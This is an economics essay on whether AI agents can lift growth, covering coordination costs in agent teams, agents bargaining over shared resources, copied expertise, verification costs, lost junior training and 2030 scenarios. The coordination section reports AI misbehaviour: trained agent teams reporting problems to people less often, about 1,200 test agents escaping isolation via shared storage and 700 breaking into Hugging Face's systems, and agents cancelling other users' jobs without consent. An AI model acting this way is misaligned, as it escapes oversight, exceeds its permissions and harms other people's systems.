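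Zarov and colleagues come closer to measuring y, because in a large firm y is roughly the exponent linking total output to the number of workers. In their teams, lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists added about a third more code. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so doubling the specialists added 58 percent. Imas and colleagues cite a range of 0.48 to 0.68 from an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord.

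All of these values are well below 1, but lines of code are a poor measure of output. N also leaves out the chief executive, so the exponent would be about 0.73 even if output rose in proportion to the size of the whole team. Imas and colleagues think the exponents probably understate the value of AI teams because they ignore how much sooner a team finishes.

### Whether the limits are shrinking

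Training appears to help agents work together. Zarov and colleagues built a team structure that raised their own trained model's scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The same structure lowered scores on 12 of the 16 for two models without this training.

During training, the agents also learned to use hierarchies. In software projects, the share of lead engineers among newly hired agents rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. When a team had a lead, the chief executive checked on the other specialists 89 percent less often. Coordination took 2.5 times as large a share of time in a team of nine as in a team of two. The share would be 8 times as large if everyone had to talk to everyone else, and 1.78 times as large in a simple reporting tree, so the measured increase was much closer to that of the tree.

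But even after training, larger teams were not always better. In open-ended projects that ran for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four specialists finished slightly ahead of a single agent, and teams with eight finished slightly behind. Training also made the teams harder to supervise. The agents still refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people.

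Stronger models do not reliably work better in teams. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models. In a sepsis task, the safety gap was about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, but 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. There was no clear overall trend, so a developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from testing one agent.

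There is little evidence about much larger groups. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits growth curves to published results for one system at only three team sizes, and warns against extending the curves to larger populations. According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. He also says that training often leaves agents working separately instead of dividing the work.

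An incident in July 2026 shows that large groups of AI agents can organise themselves, though not necessarily for the work they were given. Imas and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, meant to be isolated from one another, found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that can communicate at this scale could still waste a firm's money if they agree on the wrong goal.

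### Agents that trade with one another

Coordination also happens between firms and customers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, because they might cheaply learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep them. An agent could ask fifty builders for quotes, compare them, book one and monitor the work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay intermediaries, as in property sales and recruitment.

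The savings depend on how well an agent represents its user's preferences. Selling a house, for example, should be easier to delegate than buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the style of the kitchen, and will struggle to explain how to weigh them.

Easier search also creates new problems. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion, which arises when a market has more offers than the people in it can handle. If an employer spends ten minutes on each application and agents raise the number of applicants from 100 to 5,000, the reading time rises from about 17 hours to more than 800. The employer could use an agent to read the applications, but if they are all well written, it becomes harder to tell who really wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some prices to become harder to compare.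 Sellers have a reason to obscure prices if software would otherwise find the cheapest offer at once.

Agents with different owners also have trouble sharing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) covers 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting. Each scenario compared one agent serving all the users with a group of agents serving one user each.

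When researchers shared a computing budget, separate Opus 5 agents that could talk to one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent. As the group grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

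Agents sometimes did better without messaging each other. In the clinic, patients' agents could leave notes in shared records, and Opus 5 agents did better with only those notes than when they could also send messages. Instructions made a bigger difference. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on everything they heard and book before ending a call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent without these instructions had a success rate of 84.3 percent.

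These experiments are a hard test of bargaining but not of markets, because the agents had no prices. A researcher with an unimportant job could not sell computing time to one with an urgent job, so nothing rewarded an agent for giving way. The instructions that worked in the clinic were also specific to that clinic, and someone had to find out what was going wrong before writing them.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

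Cheaper coordination can lead a firm to do more tasks in-house or fewer. Suppose buying any task from outside involves a transaction cost of $10,000, while organising tasks inside costs $100 for the first, $200 for the second, and so on. The firm therefore keeps 100 tasks in-house. If AI halves the cost of using the market, it keeps 50. If AI halves the internal cost instead, it keeps 200, and if AI halves both, it still keeps 100. Coase made the same point about the telephone in a 1937 footnote.

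The experiments so far favour larger firms, because a single coordinator usually did better than agents that bargained with one another. But competence has improved faster than coordination, which can make firms smaller. If people have a y of 0.78 and AI agents have 0.66, replacing half of the staff with AI lowers the average to 0.72. With φ at 1.75, the best firm then has about five workers instead of seven.

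*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In its model, people direct AI agents and then combine the results. As the agents become ten times as productive, each person produces more work that others must integrate, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18.

Imas and colleagues cite early evidence from one study that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than others founded at the same time, and that managers and junior staff make up smaller shares of their workforce. These firms may not be smaller in the economic sense. A company with 15 people and 200 AI workers is economically larger than one with 20 people, but employment records include only the people. To measure firm size properly, researchers would also need to know how much computing each firm rents to run its agents.

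### If the cost never reaches zero

An economy can add AI workers even if coordination remains costly. If y stays below 1, each firm has a best size, and an economy with more AI workers can have more firms, as in Solow's model. Coordination costs then lower output per worker, and the firms still have to trade with one another, but twice as many firms can produce about twice as much.

Copying firms does not work for a single large project. Two laboratories that develop the same drug do not produce two drugs, so a project can use more workers only if its work is divided further. Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose that 5 percent of the work must be done in sequence, and that communication with each extra agent adds 0.01 percent of the time one agent would need for the whole project. The fastest team has about 97 agents and finishes 14 times as fast as one agent. If communication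 takes a hundredth of that time, the fastest team has about 975 agents but finishes only 19 times as fast as one agent. Even if communication took no time, no team could finish more than 20 times as fast.

Epoch AI calls the ability to divide, coordinate and combine work "parallelization technology", and argues that it limits how many workers research can use. Better tools could raise this limit, for instance by letting engineers test parts of a factory in simulation while others are still designing the rest. In the example, reducing the share of the project that must be done in sequence from 5 to 2.5 percent would double the maximum speed, a much larger gain than cutting communication overhead a hundredfold would bring.

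## Scarce expertise: can skill be copied?

Large projects need many people partly because nobody can learn everything the work requires. A surgeon and a radiologist each spend years learning one part of medicine, and can use that skill only until they retire. The assumption that expertise is scarce fails if a customer can buy an expert-quality answer for little more than the cost of the computing, and can rely on it without paying a person to redo the work.

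### The burden of knowledge

Nobody can buy a skill the way they can buy a factory, because each person has to spend time learning it. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) built a theory of innovation on this difference in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He argues that inventors have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, which leaves less of their career for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which forces them to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the design of the first microprocessor, but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

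Benjamin Jones looked for this burden in about 2 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to change fields between patents. The age data are the weakest part because they come from a public birthday website that covered only a non-random quarter of the inventors he looked up.

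Inventors start at about 29 in almost every field, however much there is to learn, but team size varies. Drug patents have 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Benjamin Jones argues that if a field required far more study for the same income, too few people would enter it, so fields with more to learn divide the knowledge among more specialists instead.

In his model, the burden slows growth in the same way as ideas getting harder to find, so it may be part of what β measures. A rough calculation suggests that it accounts for a little over a quarter of the 5.1 percent yearly fall in US research productivity that Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured. For someone who invents from age 29 to 65, the rising starting age shortens the working life by about 0.2 percent a year. If each team produced as many patents as before, growing teams cut patents per inventor by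 another 1.2 percent a year, for a total of 1.4 percent.

AI researchers without this burden would then lower β from 3.1 to about 2.2. With λ at 1 and the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 percent. The true effect could be larger if narrow training also makes ideas worse, or smaller if teams have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication.

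### What copying changes

Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and observation and find hard to write down. A trainee surgeon acquires it by working beside an experienced one, who can treat only one patient at a time. Ide and Talamàs (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI removes this limit. A model also learns from examples, but it stores what it learns as numbers in a file. Although people cannot read the skill out of those numbers, a firm can run the file on as many computers as it can rent.

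If skill can be copied, the average cost per case falls as the number of cases grows. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each case uses $3 of computing. The average cost is then $1,003 per case for a million cases and $4 for a billion. But training twice as many human specialists costs about twice as much. An improved model can also replace every old copy at once, whereas doctors have to learn about a better treatment one by one.

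### Routine expertise and new knowledge

Most experts apply what is already known, and a few find out something new. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model the difference by placing questions along a line with a single known answer in the middle. Routine experts extend the known answer to nearby questions, and the value of their answers falls with the distance d:

value of a routine answer = 1 − d/q.

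Beyond the distance q, a routine expert's guess is worth nothing. A "genius" works out each answer afresh, which takes more effort for distant questions:

value of a genius's answer = 1 − ηd².

The number η (eta) measures how hard new knowledge is to create. AI geniuses follow the same formula, with an η at least as large as for people. The table uses q = 0.25, with η = 1 for people and η = 3 for AI.

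| Distance from the known answer | Routine expert | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses assigns them the questions just beyond the reach of routine experts, because geniuses add the most value there. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their lead over AI is greatest.

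In this example, routine experts alone produce a total value of 0.25 across all questions. If AI takes only the questions that they leave unanswered, the total rises to 0.53. If the manager also gives AI the routine questions, it rises to 0.75. Firms therefore get more than two fifths of the gain only after they reorganise. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that existing workflows avoid hard problems, so firms at first have little use for more geniuses.

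Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI may completely displace routine experts if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. Their formula sets a weaker condition, since AI does at least as well as routine experts on every question if its η is at most 1/q². In the example, this limit is 16, which is sixteen times the human value.

However, the model leaves out the price of computing. If an AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine expert's, routine experts would still answer the questions closest to the known answer, about a tenth of their former range. The model also assumes that questions at every distance from the known answer are equally common. If most of a doctor's patients have familiar illnesses, the gain from abundant genius is smaller.

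### When AI does the work and when it only advises

Firms already save scarce experts' time by giving easy problems to other workers. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed that when it is hard to find the right person for each problem, workers should learn to solve the common ones and pass the exceptions to specialists.

Suppose a worker can solve 75 percent of problems and a specialist 95 percent, and answering a request for help takes a fifth as long as doing a job. One specialist can then support 20 workers. In the time one person needs for one job, the team of 21 completes 19 jobs, compared with about 16 if everyone worked alone. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that such hierarchies also widen the gaps in pay and knowledge, because workers who can ask for help have less reason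 to learn.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this model and assume computing is plentiful. If the agents are autonomous, meaning they can both do jobs and give advice, some of them work alone, and an agent's rent equals what it produces alone. An agent that solves 75 percent of problems therefore rents for 0.75 of a job. A specialist with 20 such agents completes 19 jobs, pays 15 in rent and keeps 4, compared with 0.95 when working alone.

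As AI improves, this premium shrinks for most specialists but not for the very best. When agents can solve 90 percent of problems, the same specialist can support 50 agents but has an income of only 2.5. A person who can solve every problem has an income of 5 in both cases. If AI could also solve every problem, that person's income would drop to 1, because the agents would no longer need help.

People with little expertise do better when AI can only advise. Someone who can solve 30 percent of problems alone can solve 75 percent with advice from the 75 percent agent, and keeps about 0.65 after paying for the agent's time. If agents are barred from doing jobs themselves, many sit idle, so their advice is free and the person keeps the full 0.75. But the idle computing lowers total output. A government that restricted AI to an advisory role would therefore reduce inequality and give up some output.

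The least skilled workers can also lose outright. If autonomous AI is only as good as an ordinary worker, the best specialists leave their human teams to supervise AI, and the least skilled get worse help than before. If AI is as good as a specialist, the least and most skilled workers gain, but those in the middle do not.

Early evidence fits both cases. A study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced staff. Where employers see AI as a replacement for basic office work, job advertisements have shifted towards senior positions. But the customer support study measured productivity, not pay. Ide and Talamàs hold each person's knowledge fixed, so their model does not show what happens to people who are still learning.

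### How good AI experts are so far

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests specialist skill in theoretical physics. It contains 50 problems collected from specialists, and the answers were not publicly available. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got 98 percent of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each scored 92 percent, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. Even at the average US labour cost of about $420 a day, a person who took a day per problem would cost about 140 times as much as the AI.

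The problems were difficult but well defined. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of the conditions, so a solver had to find, understand and adapt a known method. The test graded only final numbers. Some contributors had also used AI to help solve their own problems, so their answers may have leaked. Because there were only 50 problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to nearly 100 percent.

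Whole research projects are much harder for AI. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 56 tasks that 42 physicists had created from their own past research. The AI had to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. The original projects had taken about 270 days on average. Each of 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, tried every task three times, and the best passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. The models' main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in their knowledge of physics.

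The two tests have different standards, since a project fails if any essential requirement is missing, but the gap is too large to come from grading alone. It suggests that AI has copied skill at calculation much more completely than judgement about what to calculate and whether to believe the result. Chandra and colleagues give a similar explanation for why AI agents have not led breakthroughs in theoretical physics: a concrete calculation comes late in the scientific process, after someone has found the right question.

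Medical diagnosis combines knowledge with choices about what to ask and which tests to order. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori reported that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The test used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

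The result is good evidence that a hospital could copy the skill of diagnosing from a description. But the cases came from published records, so nobody had to examine a patient or notice a symptom missing from the file. The Stack also asks whether a system good at finding rare illnesses would recognise common ones.

### Checking as the scarce skill

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when expert work becomes cheap, the skill of checking it becomes scarce. Computing keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, a firm's experts can approve at most four times as much as they used to produce, however cheap the AI becomes. This would explain why AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, where users can judge the result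 within seconds.

The limit is tighter the more often AI is wrong. A check that catches every error pays for itself when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the check. At the 2 percent error rate in Chandra and colleagues' test, a $100 check pays for itself only if an error costs more than $5,000. At the 73 percent failure rate in You and colleagues' test, the threshold is $137. Firms can therefore leave much routine expert work unchecked, but not open-ended research.

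In mathematics, proof checkers avoid most of this cost, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one that matters.

Using one AI to check another is less safe, because Catalini et al. expect both to miss the same mistakes. Evidence from You et al. is mixed. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade work that a GPT model had already graded, and the two models agreed on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, but Opus was more lenient towards Claude models.

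A firm may also skip a check that society needs. Suppose an error costs $10,000 in total but the firm bears only $2,000 of it. At a 2 percent error rate, a $100 check prevents an average loss of $200. The firm saves only $40 of that, so it does not pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make firms bear such risks. These rules would raise demand for people who can check AI's work, and those people need years of training.

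### Fewer juniors, fewer experts

Junior lawyers, bankers and surgeons have traditionally done simple work in exchange for the chance to learn from their seniors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over that work. In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and then 20 as experts. Novices who do routine tasks meet several experts and learn from the best of them, unless they come up with a better idea themselves. Automation reduces the number of these meetings, so the next generation of experts is less skilled.

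In this model, firms automate too much. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine saves money now but does not bear the cost to later generations. Novices would accept lower pay in exchange for training, but they have no savings, so their wages cannot fall below zero.

Ide estimates the loss of yearly growth, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

Here g is normal growth of 2 percent, a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide sets at 65 percent. The number θ (theta), set at 0.5, measures how much experts differ in skill, and T is the length of each career stage, 20 years. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 percent lowers it by 0.35 percentage points.

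The larger loss about equals the extra growth of ideas in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. Even if AI also raised productivity by a one-time 7 percent, the loss would cancel that gain within 20 years and leave output 14 percent below its normal path by 2100.

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, not a forecast, and they leave out any effect of AI on innovation. They also depend heavily on x, the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which nobody has measured directly. If that share were only 30 percent, automating 30 percent of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.35. The model also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, which is doubtful for tasks like formatting documents.

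Evidence on junior hiring is mixed. Ide cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of young workers fell by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or rose. Another study found gains in jobs and pay for young workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to data that were too coarse. Research in Brazil found that AI replaced some low-paid office staff but helped younger production workers. None of this yet shows a loss of skill, which would appear only when today's juniors are due to replace their seniors.

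AI could make up for some of the missing training. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the path to mastery, much as flight simulators do for pilots. AI advisers could also help experts who learned too little as juniors, but Ide warns that having such advisers available gives juniors less reason to learn.

The loss matters most if AI stalls at a level where it can do junior work but still needs senior people to direct and check it. If AI soon does the senior work too, the economy can grow without the missing experts. If progress is slower than expected, firms may be short of senior people in the 2040s because they stopped training them.

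### The value of the expertise that remains

Automating part of a job can raise or lower its pay, depending on which tasks are automated. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson treat each occupation as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of skill. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise on average, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. Automating the difficult tasks lets more people do the job, which lowers pay. In US data covering about four decades, wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed the simpler tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it had removed the expert ones.

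The same AI system can therefore have opposite effects in different occupations. A model that writes routine contracts relieves a senior lawyer of simple work but takes over the most skilled part of a paralegal's job. In theoretical physics, calculation is highly skilled work, but the ability to choose the right question is rarer. AI that only calculates could raise the pay of physicists who choose questions well, while reducing the number of physicists the field needs.

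Whether expertise is becoming less scarce depends less on how many tasks AI can do than on the most skilled task left to people. If that task takes ten years to learn, the occupation still depends on people who are slow to train, even if AI does nine tenths of the work.

### Signs in prices, pay and training

If copying makes expertise abundant, the price of a finished expert service should fall towards the cost of the computing, and people should buy much more of it. That price must include checking the work and taking liability for it. A cheaper draft of a contract is not evidence that legal expertise is abundant if a lawyer still charges the old fee to approve it.

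The pay of ordinary specialists is a better guide to whether AI is copying expertise than the pay of top experts. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the best experts gain from autonomous AI until it can solve every problem they can, so the pay of star lawyers or surgeons could rise even while AI rapidly copies expertise. If AI is copying the skills of ordinary specialists, their pay should fall relative to that of people with less training, first in fields where customers can easily check the result. If checking becomes the scarce skill instead, the pay of auditors and senior reviewers should rise relative to that of the people who produce the work, and insurance against AI mistakes should become a larger part of the price of the service.

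A fall in the number of trainees could mean that society needs fewer experts or that it is failing to replace them. Prices and waiting times help distinguish the two. If fewer people train as radiologists while scans become cheaper and faster, AI is probably replacing the skill. If scans become more expensive and waiting times grow, junior training has probably broken down.

For research, economists could repeat Benjamin Jones's measurements on new patents. If AI frees inventors from the burden of knowledge, they should start younger, change fields more often and work with fewer human partners. Team size, starting age and specialisation all rose throughout his data, so a reversal within a few years would be easy to see.

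## How the four premises combine, and what the figures show so far

How much growth rises when one premise fails depends on which of the others still hold. For example, an AI worker without expertise can replace only some employees, and a thousand AI workers add little if they spend most of their time keeping up with each other's work.

### How coordination costs can bring back diminishing returns

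In the economy with cheap AI labour, doubling capital doubles output because the two exponents on capital add up to 1. This assumes that twice as many AI workers do twice as much work. A simple illustration, which does not come from any published model, shows what happens if they do less. Suppose that N AI workers supply only N^γ units of effective labour, with γ (gamma) below 1. If firms keep spending the same share of their capital on AI workers, output is proportional to

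K^(α + γ(1−α)).

With α at one third and γ at 0.7, the exponent is 0.8, so doubling capital raises output by only 74 percent. Suppose again that people save a quarter of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and each unit of capital at first yields one unit of output. Capital then grows by 20 percent a year at the start, slowing to 10 percent after 18 years. Output is by then almost eight times as high, so diminishing returns still allow a long boom, though growth would eventually stop without new ideas.

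Solow's reply is that the economy can add more firms instead of making each one bigger. With γ at 0.7, a thousand AI workers in one firm supply 126 units of effective labour, while ten firms of 100 supply 251. If every product needs a team of 100, an economy that grows by adding such firms has an exponent of 1 again. But because of coordination, each AI worker in a team of 100 still does only about a quarter of what it could do alone, which makes AI labour four times as expensive in practice. An economy that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year then grows by about 5 percent, though it can sustain that rate.

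Copying helps less in research, where laboratories can duplicate one another's work and λ takes the place of γ. Copying a firm cannot overcome a shortage of human experts, because each new firm needs its own. If experts' work has a fixed weight of 20 percent in production, the exponent is again 0.8.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth shows how these obstacles add up. Growth accelerates if d + λ/β is above 1, where d is the exponent on everything that people can accumulate. They estimate that λ/β is 0.32.

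| What still limits AI labour | d | λ/β | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| Coordination in production | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Coordination in production and research | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Human experts in production | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Human experts and coordination in production | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

Growth still accelerates when either human experts or coordination costs limit production, but not when both do. The sums closest to 1 could easily fall on the other side of it. The 0.32 comes from human researchers, who also have to coordinate, so lowering it to 0.22 may count part of the loss from coordination twice. The fixed weight for experts assumes that σ is 1, and experts would hold growth back more if σ were lower.

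### If one premise fails, or several

| What fails | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Slow labour growth only | A boom that fades as human experts and coordination become the limit |
| Costly innovation only | Long-run growth rises from 0.3 to 1 percent a year if β falls from 3 to 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year |
| Costly coordination only | Income rises, then growth returns to its old rate unless λ has risen too |
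| Scarce expertise only | Income rises, then growth returns to nearly its old rate |
| Slow labour growth and costly innovation | Growth accelerates, unless experts and coordination together bring the sum below 1 |
| All four | Growth accelerates until something else limits it, such as energy, building time, customers or governments |

If AI makes labour plentiful, it will probably make expertise less scarce too, because the same model supplies both. Coordination could well improve more slowly. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, doubling the number of agents fell far short of doubling output, even with models that scored well when working alone.

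### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, describe an economy in which only some of these premises no longer hold. AI takes over cognitive work, meaning the tasks of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62 percent of US workers. People still do physical work, and new ideas remain expensive. The model has no separate term for coordination costs, which would appear as slower adoption or smaller savings.

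| January 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
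| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by far more than productivity because firms also add capital. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The effects on GDP and wages depend heavily on how easily the economy can expand its capital, which here includes AI workers. If savers and chipmakers respond weakly to higher returns, the GDP gain shrinks to 21 percent and the average wage ends 9 percent below its path without AI. If they supply any amount at the old return, GDP rises by 43 percent and the average wage by 30 percent. A lasting shortage of memory chips would push the economy towards the smaller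 GDP gain and the lower average wage.

Almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital, who receive 81 percent more than without AI. Workers as a group receive 0.5 percent more. Electricians and nursing assistants gain, while analysts and office managers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

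The 15 percent growth in this scenario comes from moving work to machines very quickly, and faster research adds almost nothing. In the model, this growth could not last because AI would run out of cognitive tasks to take over. Robots might extend it, but the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason the model stops in 2030. The model also leaves out recessions, political resistance and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further layoffs.

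Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, lists unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

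The paper also includes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults. About half expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, while 40 percent thought it would never make a Nobel-level discovery. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

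The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions required for the model, and Korinek and colleagues took the remaining settings from the substantial scenario, which moves the results closer to that scenario. The survey is a useful record of what the public expects, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

### Wide but shallow use

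By late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the census data behind the scenarios. These were mostly larger firms and accounted for 32 percent of employment. Adoption has grown quickly since then, but in a November 2026 Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Workers' accounts are similar. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample and found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but by fewer than half of the workers in most of them. People who do nearly the same job therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI, so a list of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how much work it does.

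Company executives report that AI has made their firms more productive, and they expect larger gains. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that measured gains lag behind what executives perceive. The gains seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings, so it would miss some of these gains.

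### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour at US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. A month earlier, the bureau had put the same quarter at 3.6 percent. Growth over a full year, which is less noisy, was 2.4 percent, barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

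Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues think the increase probably reflects factors already at work before generative AI spread, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

If AI were causing the faster growth, productivity should be rising faster in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high exposure to AI, such as finance and professional services, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but it also did so before generative AI, and the trend in each group has stayed about the same. The figure that best supports AI optimists is productivity in non-financial corporations, which rose 5.0 percent over the year to the third quarter.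 That estimate is still preliminary and does not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The labour share falls in every scenario, but AI can explain only a little of the actual decline so far. At the level of AI use that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026, their equations imply a fall of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. The labour share had already been declining for decades.

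Effects on jobs are also small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite research showing that firms hire fewer young workers but do not lay off existing ones. Such a change spreads slowly through the workforce and barely affects the overall unemployment rate at first. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on surveys in New York and northern New Jersey, a small and unusually office-based part of the country.

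### Demand from the data-centre boom

Building data centres can raise GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive, just as building an empty hotel can. To judge whether any of the four premises is failing, we have to separate this spending from the effects of using AI.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how investment in data centres and their equipment has affected GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, and imports do not count towards US output. Higher interest rates also held back other spending. Furman concludes that the building boom alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

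Rising share prices have had about as much effect, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both booms ended, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

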